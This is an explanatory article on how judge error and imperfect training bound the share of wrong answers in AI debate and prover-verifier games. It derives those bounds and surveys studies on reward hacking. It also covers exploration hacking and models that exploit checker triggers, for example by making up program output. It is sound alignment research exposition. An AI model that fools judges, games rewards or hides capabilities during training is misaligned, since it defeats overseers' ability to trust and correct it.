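# How judge error and imperfect training bound the share of dishonest answers in debate and prover-verifier games

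## The setting: questions, debaters, judges and payoffs

AI debate and prover-verifier games are two methods for training an AI model on questions whose answers its trainers cannot check. In both, the model earns reward by winning a game decided by a judge that knows less, or can compute less, than the model. The judge may be a person or a smaller model. Trainers want such methods because a model trained on human approval learns to produce whatever people approve, and approval no longer shows whether work is right once the work is too long or too difficult for anyone to assess.

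The theory behind debate and prover-verifier games comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak but trustworthy checker can get reliable answers from a powerful but untrusted prover. Researchers have used it to prove that, under suitable rules, answering correctly is the strategy that wins most. Real systems don't meet the conditions of these theorems, because judges make mistakes and training stops before a model finds its best strategy. The useful results for these systems are approximate, and put an upper limit on the share of questions the trained model gets wrong.

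### Why a judge who cannot check an answer can still reward the right one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method and explained it with the example of counting primes, given here with figures added. There are 78,498 primes below one million, a count that no judge could confirm with pencil and paper. Suppose one debater, Alice, answers 78,500. The rules require her to split her count into the primes below 500,000 and the primes above. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, and because hers have to add up to 78,500, at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in two, and Bob picks again. After twenty splits, only one number is in dispute. The judge only has to test whether it is prime to see that Alice's count is wrong, and she loses. If she had answered 78,498 and counted correctly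 at every split, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

The rules turn a false answer from Alice into a small dispute that the judge can settle without learning how many primes there are. Alice loses that dispute, so if she foresees this, she does better by starting with the truth. This depends on Bob picking the half with the false count each time. Bob may be able to tell that the total is false but lack the computing power to find where the error is, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

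### The two games in outline

A debate starts with a question from some pool. Suppose the question is whether a change to a program is correct, an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Alice answers that it is. Bob challenges her by pointing to a function that he claims returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a call to an outside library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs. The judge looks up the version and gives a verdict, which determines the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the winner gains what the loser loses, and over many questions these payoffs train both players. In Irving and colleagues' method, both debaters state an answer and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.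 After training, the method needs only the opening answer.

A prover-verifier game usually has no opponent arguing the other side. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, paired a powerful prover with a weaker verifier, which acts as the judge. The verifier earns reward for the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth. One task asks whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot and answers yes only if the plus is there. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. Their prover earns reward for correct and convincing solutions in its "helpful" role, and for wrong and convincing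 ones in its "sneaky" role. A smaller model learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and the two sides train in alternating rounds. The verifier learns from labelled solutions, so this procedure needs problems with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody has the labels.

### From perfect play to near-perfect play

Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a fast judge under whom optimal play in their debate game gives the correct answer. PSPACE is roughly the class of questions that a computer can settle with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Without a debate, a fast judge who checks a proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, whose correct answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing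 power who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy. For trained models, they hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they called an empirical matter.

Later work considered debaters that have limited computing power and play slightly worse than perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power beats a dishonest one with unlimited power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues then proved, for the prover-estimator protocol of 2026, that a model that has only nearly reached its best strategy still answers most questions correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the argument a developer might make for deploying a research agent inside an AI company. A result of this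 kind would support one of the argument's four main claims, that near equilibrium the agent errs in at most a fixed fraction of cases.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

The approximate theorems start from a *distribution over questions*, which gives each possible question a probability of being asked. For example, the questions might be last year's code changes at one company, each equally likely. Every share of questions in the bounds is measured under that distribution, so if cryptography makes up 1% of the pool, a model can get every cryptography question wrong and still have only a 1% share of wrong answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, defined the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and distinguished debates with a small error on average from debates with a small error in the worst case. The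 protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, has a guarantee for each individual question, but most of the results on near-perfect play concern the average.

A *policy* is a player's complete rule for what to answer on every question and what to reply after every exchange. For example, "always claim that the code is correct" is a policy. A neural network's weights determine its policy. A player's *expected payoff* is its average payoff over the questions in the pool and over any randomness in the players and the judge. If the payoff is the chance of winning, a debater who wins 90% of the time on half the questions and 70% on the rest has an expected payoff of 0.8.

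The small game below illustrates the remaining terms. Its payoffs are invented, and each is Alice's chance of winning. Bob's chance is 1 minus Alice's.

| | Bob challenges the weakest point | Bob challenges a point at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers correctly | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Alice answers dishonestly | 0.30 | 0.97 |

A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. Against a Bob who challenges at random, Alice's best response is to answer dishonestly, because that earns her 0.97, while answering honestly earns 0.95. The theorems therefore require a competent opponent as well as a competent judge.

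In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. Here, Alice answers correctly and Bob attacks the weakest point. Switching alone would lower Alice's payoff from 0.90 to 0.30, or Bob's from 0.10 to 0.05.

Training does not land exactly there. Suppose Alice answers dishonestly on 5% of the questions and correctly on the rest, while Bob keeps finding the weakest point. Her expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87, which is 0.03 less than the most she could get. This gap is her *training shortfall*, written α. A pair of policices is an *approximate equilibrium* if neither player's shortfall exceeds α, so this pair is one for α = 0.03. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a separate tolerance for each player, which is useful when one side trains better than the other.

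In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a policy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and give its best response. In the blue-plus game, suppose that the verifier ignores the prover's coordinates and guesses. The prover then has no reason to send useful coordinates, and the verifier has no reason to read useless ones. Anil and colleagues point out that this is a Nash equilibrium, though a worthless one. It is not a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, because a verifier that committed to checking the coordinates would get true ones from the prover and could stop guessing. They compared eight orders of play and found that reaching an equilibrium was equivalent to having a working protocol only in the two where the verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the question.

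In prover-estimator debate the answering player leads. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium by two conditions. The follower's reply must come within α of the best reply to every policy the leader might have chosen, and the leader's own policy must come within α of the best one, given those replies. The Alice who slips on 5% of questions, facing a Bob who finds the weakest point whatever she does, meets this definition for α = 0.03. The first condition is demanding because it covers every policy, so a Bob who replies well to the Alice that training produced but badly to some other policy she might have chosen does not qualify.

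The rules of a game are *complete* if an honest player who is right can win, and *sound* if a dishonest player cannot win more than a stated share of the time. In practice, both are expressed as win rates. In the table, a correct Alice wins at least 90% of the time whatever Bob does, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 30% of the time against a good Bob. Kirchner and colleagues do not expect neural networks to achieve perfect completeness or soundness, and instead look for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is rarely fooled by a limited set of attacks.

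### What counts as dishonest

In the theorems, an answer is honest when it is correct. Buhl and colleagues explicitly adopt the same definition. Across this literature, words such as "lie" and "deception" likewise refer to wrong answers, whatever the model intended, because the payoff depends only on what the players write and what the judge decides. A theorem about payoffs can therefore only distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

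Under this definition, an innocent mistake counts as dishonest, so the theorems also assume that some available policy can answer nearly every question correctly. A true statement chosen to mislead counts as honest, and Buhl and colleagues concede that debate might miss such statements. Every deliberately false answer is still wrong, so a limit on wrong answers also limits deliberately false ones, though loosely if most errors are innocent. The limit doesn't show which errors are deliberate, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the system has placed each remaining error where it does the most harm.

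### The judge as an oracle, and the judge as a source of error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a short question with yes or no in a single step. The debaters may also consult it, which represents what a model has already learned about how people judge. Each query by the judge represents a person giving a rating, so the number of those queries measures the human time required. The classical theorems that let a weak checker verify a single powerful prover no longer hold once the computation consults a black box, but adding a second, competing prover makes efficient checking possible again.

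In these models, the correct answer to a large question is the one that follows from the oracle's answers to the small ones. Real judges err in two ways. *Random judge error*, e, is the probability that noise favouring neither side flips a verdict, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. *Systematic judge error*, β, is the share of judged items on which the judge reliably favours the wrong answer, as when most people share a misconception. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry about the systematic ones. If people reliably misjudge a small question and the oracle copies them, the wrong answer counts as correct by definition, and the theorem still holds.

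The one experiment in the 2018 proposal shows how an opponent finds such errors. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and used it as the judge. On randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit in advance, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, although the judge still saw only six pixels. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Both players chose their pixels by a search that had full access to the judge, so the liar could look for mistakes the judge made repeatedly.

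### The form of the bounds

The results use two more quantities besides the training shortfall and judge error. The *dishonest fraction*, γ, is the share of questions in the pool that the trained model answers dishonestly. The *payoff gap*, Δ, is a player's smallest expected loss in payoff from answering a question dishonestly when the opponent replies well. In the table, it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

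In each bound, the dishonest fraction is at most the training shortfall divided by the payoff gap, plus a term for judge error. This is because each dishonest answer lowers the payoff by at least the gap, and the average loss over all questions is at most the shortfall. For the Alice who answered 5% of questions dishonestly, the division gives 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%, exactly her rate, because every dishonest answer in this toy game lowers her payoff by the same amount. With a gap of 0.02, the same shortfall would give 150%, which doesn't limit the dishonest fraction.

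## From a shortfall in reward to a limit on dishonest answers

The 5% figure for Alice depended on Bob finding the weakest point every time. A trained Bob will miss some flaws, and each miss lets a dishonest answer earn more reward than it should. A limit on dishonest answers therefore has to account for Bob's failures as well as Alice's.

The 2018 proposal for debate had no such limit. Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system can reach optimal play, so it matters whether debaters that play almost optimally still tell the truth. They hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead the judge, and admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". Kovařík and Carey's error limits apply only to debaters in an exact Nash equilibrium, not to pairs that come close to one.

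### The inequality and its proof

The proof below works for any zero-sum game in which Alice answers questions and Bob challenges her answers. It simplifies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof for prover-estimator debate by omitting the terms for questions that an honest Alice can't handle and for the limits on Bob's computing power. Alice's shortfall is α₁, Bob's is α₂, and the average payoff that Alice earns after training is u.

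1. Alice has an honest policy that earns at least v on average, whatever Bob does. In the invented game from the previous section, v is 0.90.
2. Suppose that Alice's trained policy answers a fraction γ of the questions dishonestly. Bob has a reply that holds her to v on the questions she answers correctly and to v − Δ on the others. Against that reply she earns at most (1 − γ) × v + γ × (v − Δ), which simplifies to v − γΔ.
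3. If Alice switched to the honest policy, she would earn at least v. No switch can gain her more than α₁, so u is at least v − α₁. If Bob switched to the reply that punishes her dishonest answers, she would earn at most v − γΔ. Whatever he gains by switching she loses, and he can gain at most α₂, so u is at most v − γΔ + α₂.

Together, these two limits on u give v − α₁ ≤ v − γΔ + α₂. The v cancels, which leaves

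γ ≤ (α₁ + α₂) / Δ

If neither shortfall exceeds α, this becomes γ ≤ 2α/Δ.

The proof covers both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. In a Stackelberg game, Bob would change his reply if Alice switched to the honest policy, but she would still earn v because that policy earns v against every reply. The reply Bob uses to punish Alice can be one that works only against her current policy.

The first two steps must use the same v. If some questions are too difficult for Alice, her honest policy might secure only 0.888 in a game where v is 0.90. The difference of 0.012 is then added to the shortfalls in the numerator, and with a gap of 0.60 it raises the limit by 2 percentage points.

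### Which input matters most

Suppose the gap is 0.60 and each player's shortfall is 0.03, meaning either could win 3 more debates in every 100 by switching to a better policy. The limit is then (0.03 + 0.03) / 0.60, or 10%. The table varies one or two inputs at a time.

| Alice's shortfall | Bob's shortfall | Payoff gap | Limit on the dishonest fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 10% |
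| 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 7.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.60 | 7.5% |
| 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 6.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 100% |

A small change in either shortfall changes the limit more than an equal change in the gap. Starting from the top row, adding 0.01 to either shortfall raises the limit by about 1.7 points, while subtracting 0.01 from the gap raises it by less than 0.2. But the gap varies far more between sets of rules, and it also depends on the judge's accuracy.

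Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of how small the gap can get. In a simple recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into q subclaims at each of d rounds, and Bob picks one at random each time. If only one final subclaim is false, he reaches it with probability 1/q^d, which is also the gap. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, the gap is 0.001. To keep the limit at 10%, the two shortfalls would have to total no more than 0.0001. Training would also be slow, because Bob would catch a flaw in only about one debate in a thousand.

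Trainers can't fix this by increasing the rewards. If they multiply every payoff by a thousand, the gap becomes 1, but the same two policies' shortfalls also become a thousand times as large, so the limit does not change.

### A pair of policies that reaches the limit

These three inputs alone can't give a tighter limit, because some pairs of policies reach this one exactly. In the invented game, suppose Alice answers 10% of the questions dishonestly. Bob attacks the weakest point of every correct answer, but he misses the weakest point of about 45% of dishonest answers and challenges those at random. A dishonest answer then wins 30% of the time when Bob attacks its weakest point and 97% of the time when he challenges it at random, for an average of 60%.

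Alice's payoff is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87. Her best policy against this Bob is to answer everything correctly and earn 0.90, so her shortfall is 0.03. Bob's best policy is to attack the weakest point every time, which would reduce her payoff to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84, so his shortfall is also 0.03. Both players are within the tolerance, and the dishonest fraction is the full 10%.

The same construction works for any gap Δ and tolerance α, as long as 2α/Δ is at most 1. Alice answers a fraction 2α/Δ of the questions dishonestly. On each of these, Bob lets her keep half of the gap, so she loses Δ/2 and he gives up Δ/2. Each player's average shortfall is therefore exactly α.

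Most pairs of policies with these shortfalls will have a smaller dishonest fraction. Another Alice might answer every question correctly but defend them clumsily, and so win only 87% of her debates against a Bob who attacks well. Her shortfall is also 0.03, although she is never dishonest. The inequality has to allow for the worst case, in which all of the lost reward comes from dishonest answers.

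### Why the critic's shortfall counts as much as Alice's

Bob's shortfall matters, even though only Alice's answers are used after training, because Alice's reward for honesty depends on Bob. Suppose he misses the weakest point in nine out of ten dishonest answers. Dishonest answers then win about 90% of the time, as often as correct ones. If Alice answers 5% of questions dishonestly, she loses nothing, so her shortfall is zero and training gives her no reason to change. The whole 5% comes from Bob's shortfall, which is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03.

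If Bob gets slightly worse at catching dishonest answers, they earn Alice more reward than correct ones, and training pushes her towards them. His own shortfall in reward then grows with each one he misses, which gives him more reason to improve. But if Alice is rarely dishonest, he gains little by improving. When one answer in a thousand is dishonest, missing nine in ten of them lowers his average reward by only 0.0006.

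Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she trains against a Bob who is close to his best reply. Keeping him close is easier if his best reply doesn't depend on what Alice does. Li and colleagues argue that training is more stable under their protocol because one policy is best for Bob against every Alice.

Restrictions on what Bob may say can shrink the gap without adding to his shortfall. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debaters trained against a frozen AI judge showed less reward hacking (winning by fooling the judge) than a baseline. The researchers had to limit debaters to 150 words to keep training stable, and they report that the limit stopped the critic from saying enough. A critic who makes the best possible use of 150 words has no shortfall, because a shortfall compares a player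 only with policies that the rules allow. If some flaws take 300 words to explain, the limit makes the gap smaller on those questions.

### Reported probabilities and the square-root limit

The inequality requires every dishonest answer to lower the reward by at least Δ. This suits yes-or-no answers, which can't be slightly wrong, but not reported probabilities, where a small misreport lowers the reward very little.

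Suppose that trainers ask a model for the probability q that something will happen, and penalize it under the Brier rule by (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q equals p, and reporting any other q adds exactly (p − q)². Rules that minimize the average penalty when the model reports the true probability are called proper scoring rules, or proper losses.

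If the model's average shortfall is α, the average of (p − q)² is also α, so a typical misreport is √α. A shortfall of 0.01 means a typical misreport of 0.1, such as reporting 70% when the truth is 60%. Reducing the shortfall tenfold, to 0.001, only reduces the typical misreport to about 0.03. By contrast, with a gap of 0.60, the same reduction in both players' shortfalls would lower the limit on dishonest answers from 3.3% to 0.33%.

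Choosing another scoring rule doesn't remove the square root. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, proved that for a broad class of strictly proper losses, where only a truthful report minimizes expected loss, the guaranteed limit on the misreport can't shrink faster than the square root of the shortfall. This class includes the logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the cross-entropy loss common in deep learning. Their general inequality implies that the logarithmic rule also limits the misreport to √α when there are two outcomes.

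The limit is again linear in the shortfall if only large misreports count. Under the Brier rule, a misreport of more than 0.1 lowers the expected reward by more than 0.01, so the limit uses a gap of only 0.01. There is no opponent, so only the model's own shortfall matters. A shortfall of 0.001 means that the model misreports by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of questions.

### What the inequality assumes

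The proof assumes that the gap holds on every question. If Alice loses no reward by answering some questions dishonestly, she can be dishonest on all of them with no shortfall, so their share must be added to the limit. But the proof needs only the weaker assumption that Bob can make Alice's average loss over her dishonest answers at least Δ, whichever questions she answers dishonestly. Prover-estimator debate has a guarantee of this average kind, with a small error term. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each question, but accept that the average version is enough to make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions.

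The limit also assumes that each shortfall compares a player's policy with the best one available. A player's raw results can't replace this comparison. In the invented game, a perfect Bob has a shortfall of zero even though he wins only 10% of his debates against an honest Alice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model where a Proposer answers a series of questions and a Responder challenges the answers. If the verifier upholds the Proposer's answer in every round whatever the Responder does, the Responder loses every round. A useless Responder therefore has the same worst-case loss as an excellent one. The paper also proves that when both players only minimise their worst-case losses, the Proposer's loss puts no upper limit on the number of mistakes the debate makes.

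Training can also stop improving while the shortfall is still large. Suppose Bob has only ever challenged at random and Alice answers every question dishonestly. She wins 97% of the time and can't do better, and small changes to his random challenges don't improve his results. If he attacked the weakest point, she would win only 30% of the time, so his shortfall is 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. Dividing by the gap of 0.60 gives more than 100%, so the inequality sets no limit on the share of dishonest answers, which is consistent with Alice always being dishonest.

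Buhl and colleagues separate these two conditions in their safety case. They expect diminishing returns from training to show that the players have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to a player's strategy don't raise its reward. To show that this equilibrium is also close to a global one, they want evidence that neither model engaged in exploration hacking, which means deliberately not trying certain rewarding strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. They don't yet know how to get such evidence reliably, and estimating the shortfall is a separate problem.

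Finally, the limit applies only to the distribution of questions used in training. Suppose Alice answers dishonestly on every cryptography question and no others, and cryptography makes up 1% of her training questions. If she moves to a team where it makes up 30%, her dishonest fraction rises to 30% without any change in her policy. If no question becomes more than three times as likely as it was in training, the fraction can at most triple, so a limit of 10% becomes 30%.

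Buhl and colleagues propose handling such changes by continuing to train the model while the company uses it. Debates would evaluate every answer it gives, and the trainers would update it at regular intervals under the same reward. The limit would then apply to the questions people actually ask, with a delay that depends on the time between updates.

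## How judge errors change the limit

In the invented game, an honest Alice wins 90% of her debates against a good Bob and a dishonest Alice wins 30%. Those win rates depend partly on the judge. A worse judge raises the limit on the dishonest fraction, and the size of the increase depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. More training can make up for random errors, which shrink the payoff gap between honesty and lying. It doesn't fix systematic errors, because they make lying the best strategy on some questions and training teaches Alice to lie more reliably on those questions.

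### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a tired rater flips each verdict with probability e. If Alice would have won with probability w, she now wins with probability w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w. The first e is the same for every answer, so it cancels when she compares two answers, and the gap between them falls from Δ to (1 − 2e)Δ. With e = 0.1, Alice's chance of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.82 when she is honest and rises from 0.30 to 0.34 when she is dishonest. The gap falls from 0.60 to 0.48, and if each player's shortfall is still 0.03, the limit on the share of dishonest answers rises from 10% to 12.5%.

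In the simplest, one-step contest, Alice gives an answer, Bob defends the opposite, and the judge picks the correct side with probability a. An honest Alice wins with probability a and a dishonest one with probability 1 − a, so the gap between these probabilities is 2a − 1.

| Judge accuracy | Payoff gap | Limit if each shortfall is 0.03 | Limit if each shortfall is 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 6.7% | 0.7% |
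| 80% | 0.60 | 10% | 1% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 20% | 2% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Many judges err more in one direction than the other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training on noisy rewards, shows that a good answer's expected reward exceeds a bad one's by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A judge who rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, the same as a judge who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer. The two kinds of error may still affect training differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. In one set of code-generation experiments with J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

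The noise also multiplies the players' shortfalls by (1 − 2e), so the limit doesn't change for a fixed pair of policies. The limits in the table get worse because the table holds the shortfall at 0.03 while the gap shrinks. At 80% accuracy, 0.03 is 5% of what Alice loses by answering every question dishonestly. At 55% accuracy it is 30%, so training that stops at a shortfall of 0.03 stops much further from honesty than it would at 80%.

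More training fixes this, because honesty remains Alice's best policy as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The number of debates trainers need to tell which of two policies wins more often is proportional to a(1 − a)/(2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy. They therefore need about 56 times as many debates with a 55% accurate judge as with an 80% accurate one.

The experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey mostly agree with the formula, although they use one model and a checker, with no opponent. One study flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% without flips. It didn't learn when 50% were flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors also lowered final accuracy when the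 training budget was fixed.

### What a panel of judges repairs

Trainers can also reduce random error by asking several judges and taking the majority verdict. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With 101 independent judges who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and the limit in the table falls from 60% to about 9%.

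These figures hold only if the judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this for panels of language models on 1,000 labelled items. The researchers measured each model's pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty, then simulated a panel whose members kept those patterns but voted independently. The nine real judges were worth about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi report that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

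On questions that most judges get wrong, a larger panel is less likely to reward the right answer. If only 40% of judges would recognise the right answer, a single judge drawn at random rewards it 40% of the time, while a majority of 101 such judges rewards it about 2% of the time. Majority voting turns an error that varied from judge to judge into a systematic one.

### Systematic errors add to the limit

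Now suppose that on a share β of the questions the judge reliably favours the wrong answer, and that a dishonest Alice does as well there as an honest Alice does elsewhere. Alice's best policy is to give whichever answer the judge favours. The proof from the previous section still works if it counts departures from the judge's preference instead of departures from the truth, so the trained Alice goes against the judge on at most (α₁ + α₂)/Δ of the questions. The judge goes against the truth on β of them. Together these give

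γ ≤ β + (α₁ + α₂)/Δ

The same argument also gives a lower limit, because Alice can be honest on the misjudged questions only by going against the judge:

γ ≥ β − (α₁ + α₂)/Δ

If the judge gets 5% of the questions systematically wrong, each shortfall is 0.006 and the gap is 0.60, then Alice answers between 3% and 7% of the questions dishonestly. As training brings the shortfalls towards zero, both limits approach 5%. With perfect training, she would give the wrong answer to every question that the judge gets wrong.

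A judge's average accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Each judge in this table is right 80% of the time.

| Judge | Limit if each shortfall is 0.03 | Limit if each shortfall is 0.003 | Limit with perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Always wrong on 10% of questions, right 89% of the time on the rest | 17.7% | 10.8% | 10% |
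| Always wrong on 20% of questions, always right on the rest | 26% | 20.6% | 20% |

Trainers could tell the first judge from the third by asking each the same question many times, because only the first would change its verdict. This test doesn't work for a bias that the judge shares with whoever is checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight protocols of this kind.

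### How errors spread over the final subquestions

In a recursive debate, the judge sees only the small question at the end. A low error rate on small questions may not be enough, because each large question can end in many different small ones, and a debater may be able to choose among them.

Suppose a debate on one question can end at any of N final subquestions, and each has an independent probability β of being one the judge reliably gets wrong. The probability that the judge gets all of them right is (1 − β)^N, so the share of questions with at least one exploitable subquestion is 1 − (1 − β)^N.

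| Judge's error rate on subquestions | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Three rounds that each split every claim into ten subclaims give 1,000 final subquestions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If the errors all fall in one subject, they affect fewer questions. For β = 1% and N = 100, the share of affected questions could be as low as 1%, if the judge gets every subquestion wrong on one question in a hundred, or as high as 100%, if the judge gets one subquestion wrong on every question.

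The effect of these errors depends on who chooses the path. In the debate about counting primes, Bob picks the half he disputes. Even if Alice's count is correct, a Bob who knows where the judge errs can steer towards a true subclaim that the judge will reject. With 100 subquestions and a 1% error rate, he can do this on 63% of the questions. An honest Alice then earns no more than a dishonest one on those questions, so the full 63% must be added to the limit.

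If a random draw picks the path instead, Bob can't steer the debate, and an honest Alice loses only 1% of her debates to judge error. But the gap then shrinks, as in the simple recursive debate described earlier, and is about 0.01 if only one of the hundred subclaims is false. A random draw also doesn't help if Alice can arrange her argument so that the judge accepts its only false subclaim, because she then wins wherever the debate ends.

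In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the path, so she can steer towards the judge's mistakes. However, she gains from them only if Bob fails to predict them.

Random errors on the final subquestions don't spread in this way, because each debate ends at one subquestion and the judge flips that verdict with probability e, whichever subquestion it is. Neither player can steer the debate towards an error the judge hasn't made yet. A 1% random error rate on subquestions therefore flips about 1% of verdicts, whether N is 10 or 1,000.

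### Why accuracy before training doesn't limit error after it

Training changes which answers the model gives, so a judge error rate measured before training may be the wrong value for β. For example, if the judge errs on 0.1% of a sample of the model's answers before training, it may err on a different share of the answers the model gives afterward.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general result about optimising a substitute for the real goal. Let f be the true value of a policy and f̂ the score that the substitute gives it. For a judge, f could be the share of questions a policy answers correctly and f̂ the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The regret is the true value lost by choosing the policy with the highest score instead of the best policy. It is at most the sum of two terms:

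1. The first term is small if the judge doesn't seriously underrate at least one good policy.
2. The second term is the largest amount by which the judge overrates any policy at all.

The second term is the problem because one badly overrated policy can make it large, however accurate the judge is on the others. Buckman and colleagues also show that the limit is tight, so these two terms alone cannot give a better one.

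For example, suppose the judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. The untrained model uses the phrase in one answer in a thousand, so a test on its answers would find at most a 0.1% error rate. A policy that always uses the phrase gets every answer accepted, even if all of them are wrong. If the best honest policy answers 90% of the questions correctly, training can replace it with a policy that answers none correctly, for a regret of 0.9. The regret depends on the judge's error on every policy that training might reach, but the test measured that error only on the starting policy.

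Buckman and colleagues propose subtracting from each policy's score an allowance for how wrong the score might be. With a large enough allowance, the second term disappears. They study learning from a fixed dataset, where the amount of data indicates how uncertain each score is. A trainer with a biased judge would need a similar allowance for answers nobody has seen yet, and that allowance would have to cover biases nobody has noticed.

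Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this failure in a controlled experiment. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program could check exactly, and then added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the models learned to use another format.

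Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working and stopped improving at a lower level. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write code without running it and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. The checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how much reward a trigger adds and how often the untrained model already produces it. Consistent with this, the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

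The same shift occurs with less artificial judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In another study, a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. Exploitation isn't inevitable, though. One set of leaky programming tests inflated the reward during training, but the errors didn't grow over 800 steps and accuracy on other problems didn't fall. A judge's accuracy before training doesn't show which of these outcomes will follow.

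In debate, Bob has a reason to expose wrong answers, which removes errors the judge would correct after hearing a good objection. Errors that survive the best objection remain, and these are the ones β counts. Bob's training also rewards him for finding true claims that the judge will reject, so two models are now searching for the judge's mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI systems write safety research, optimisation would concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

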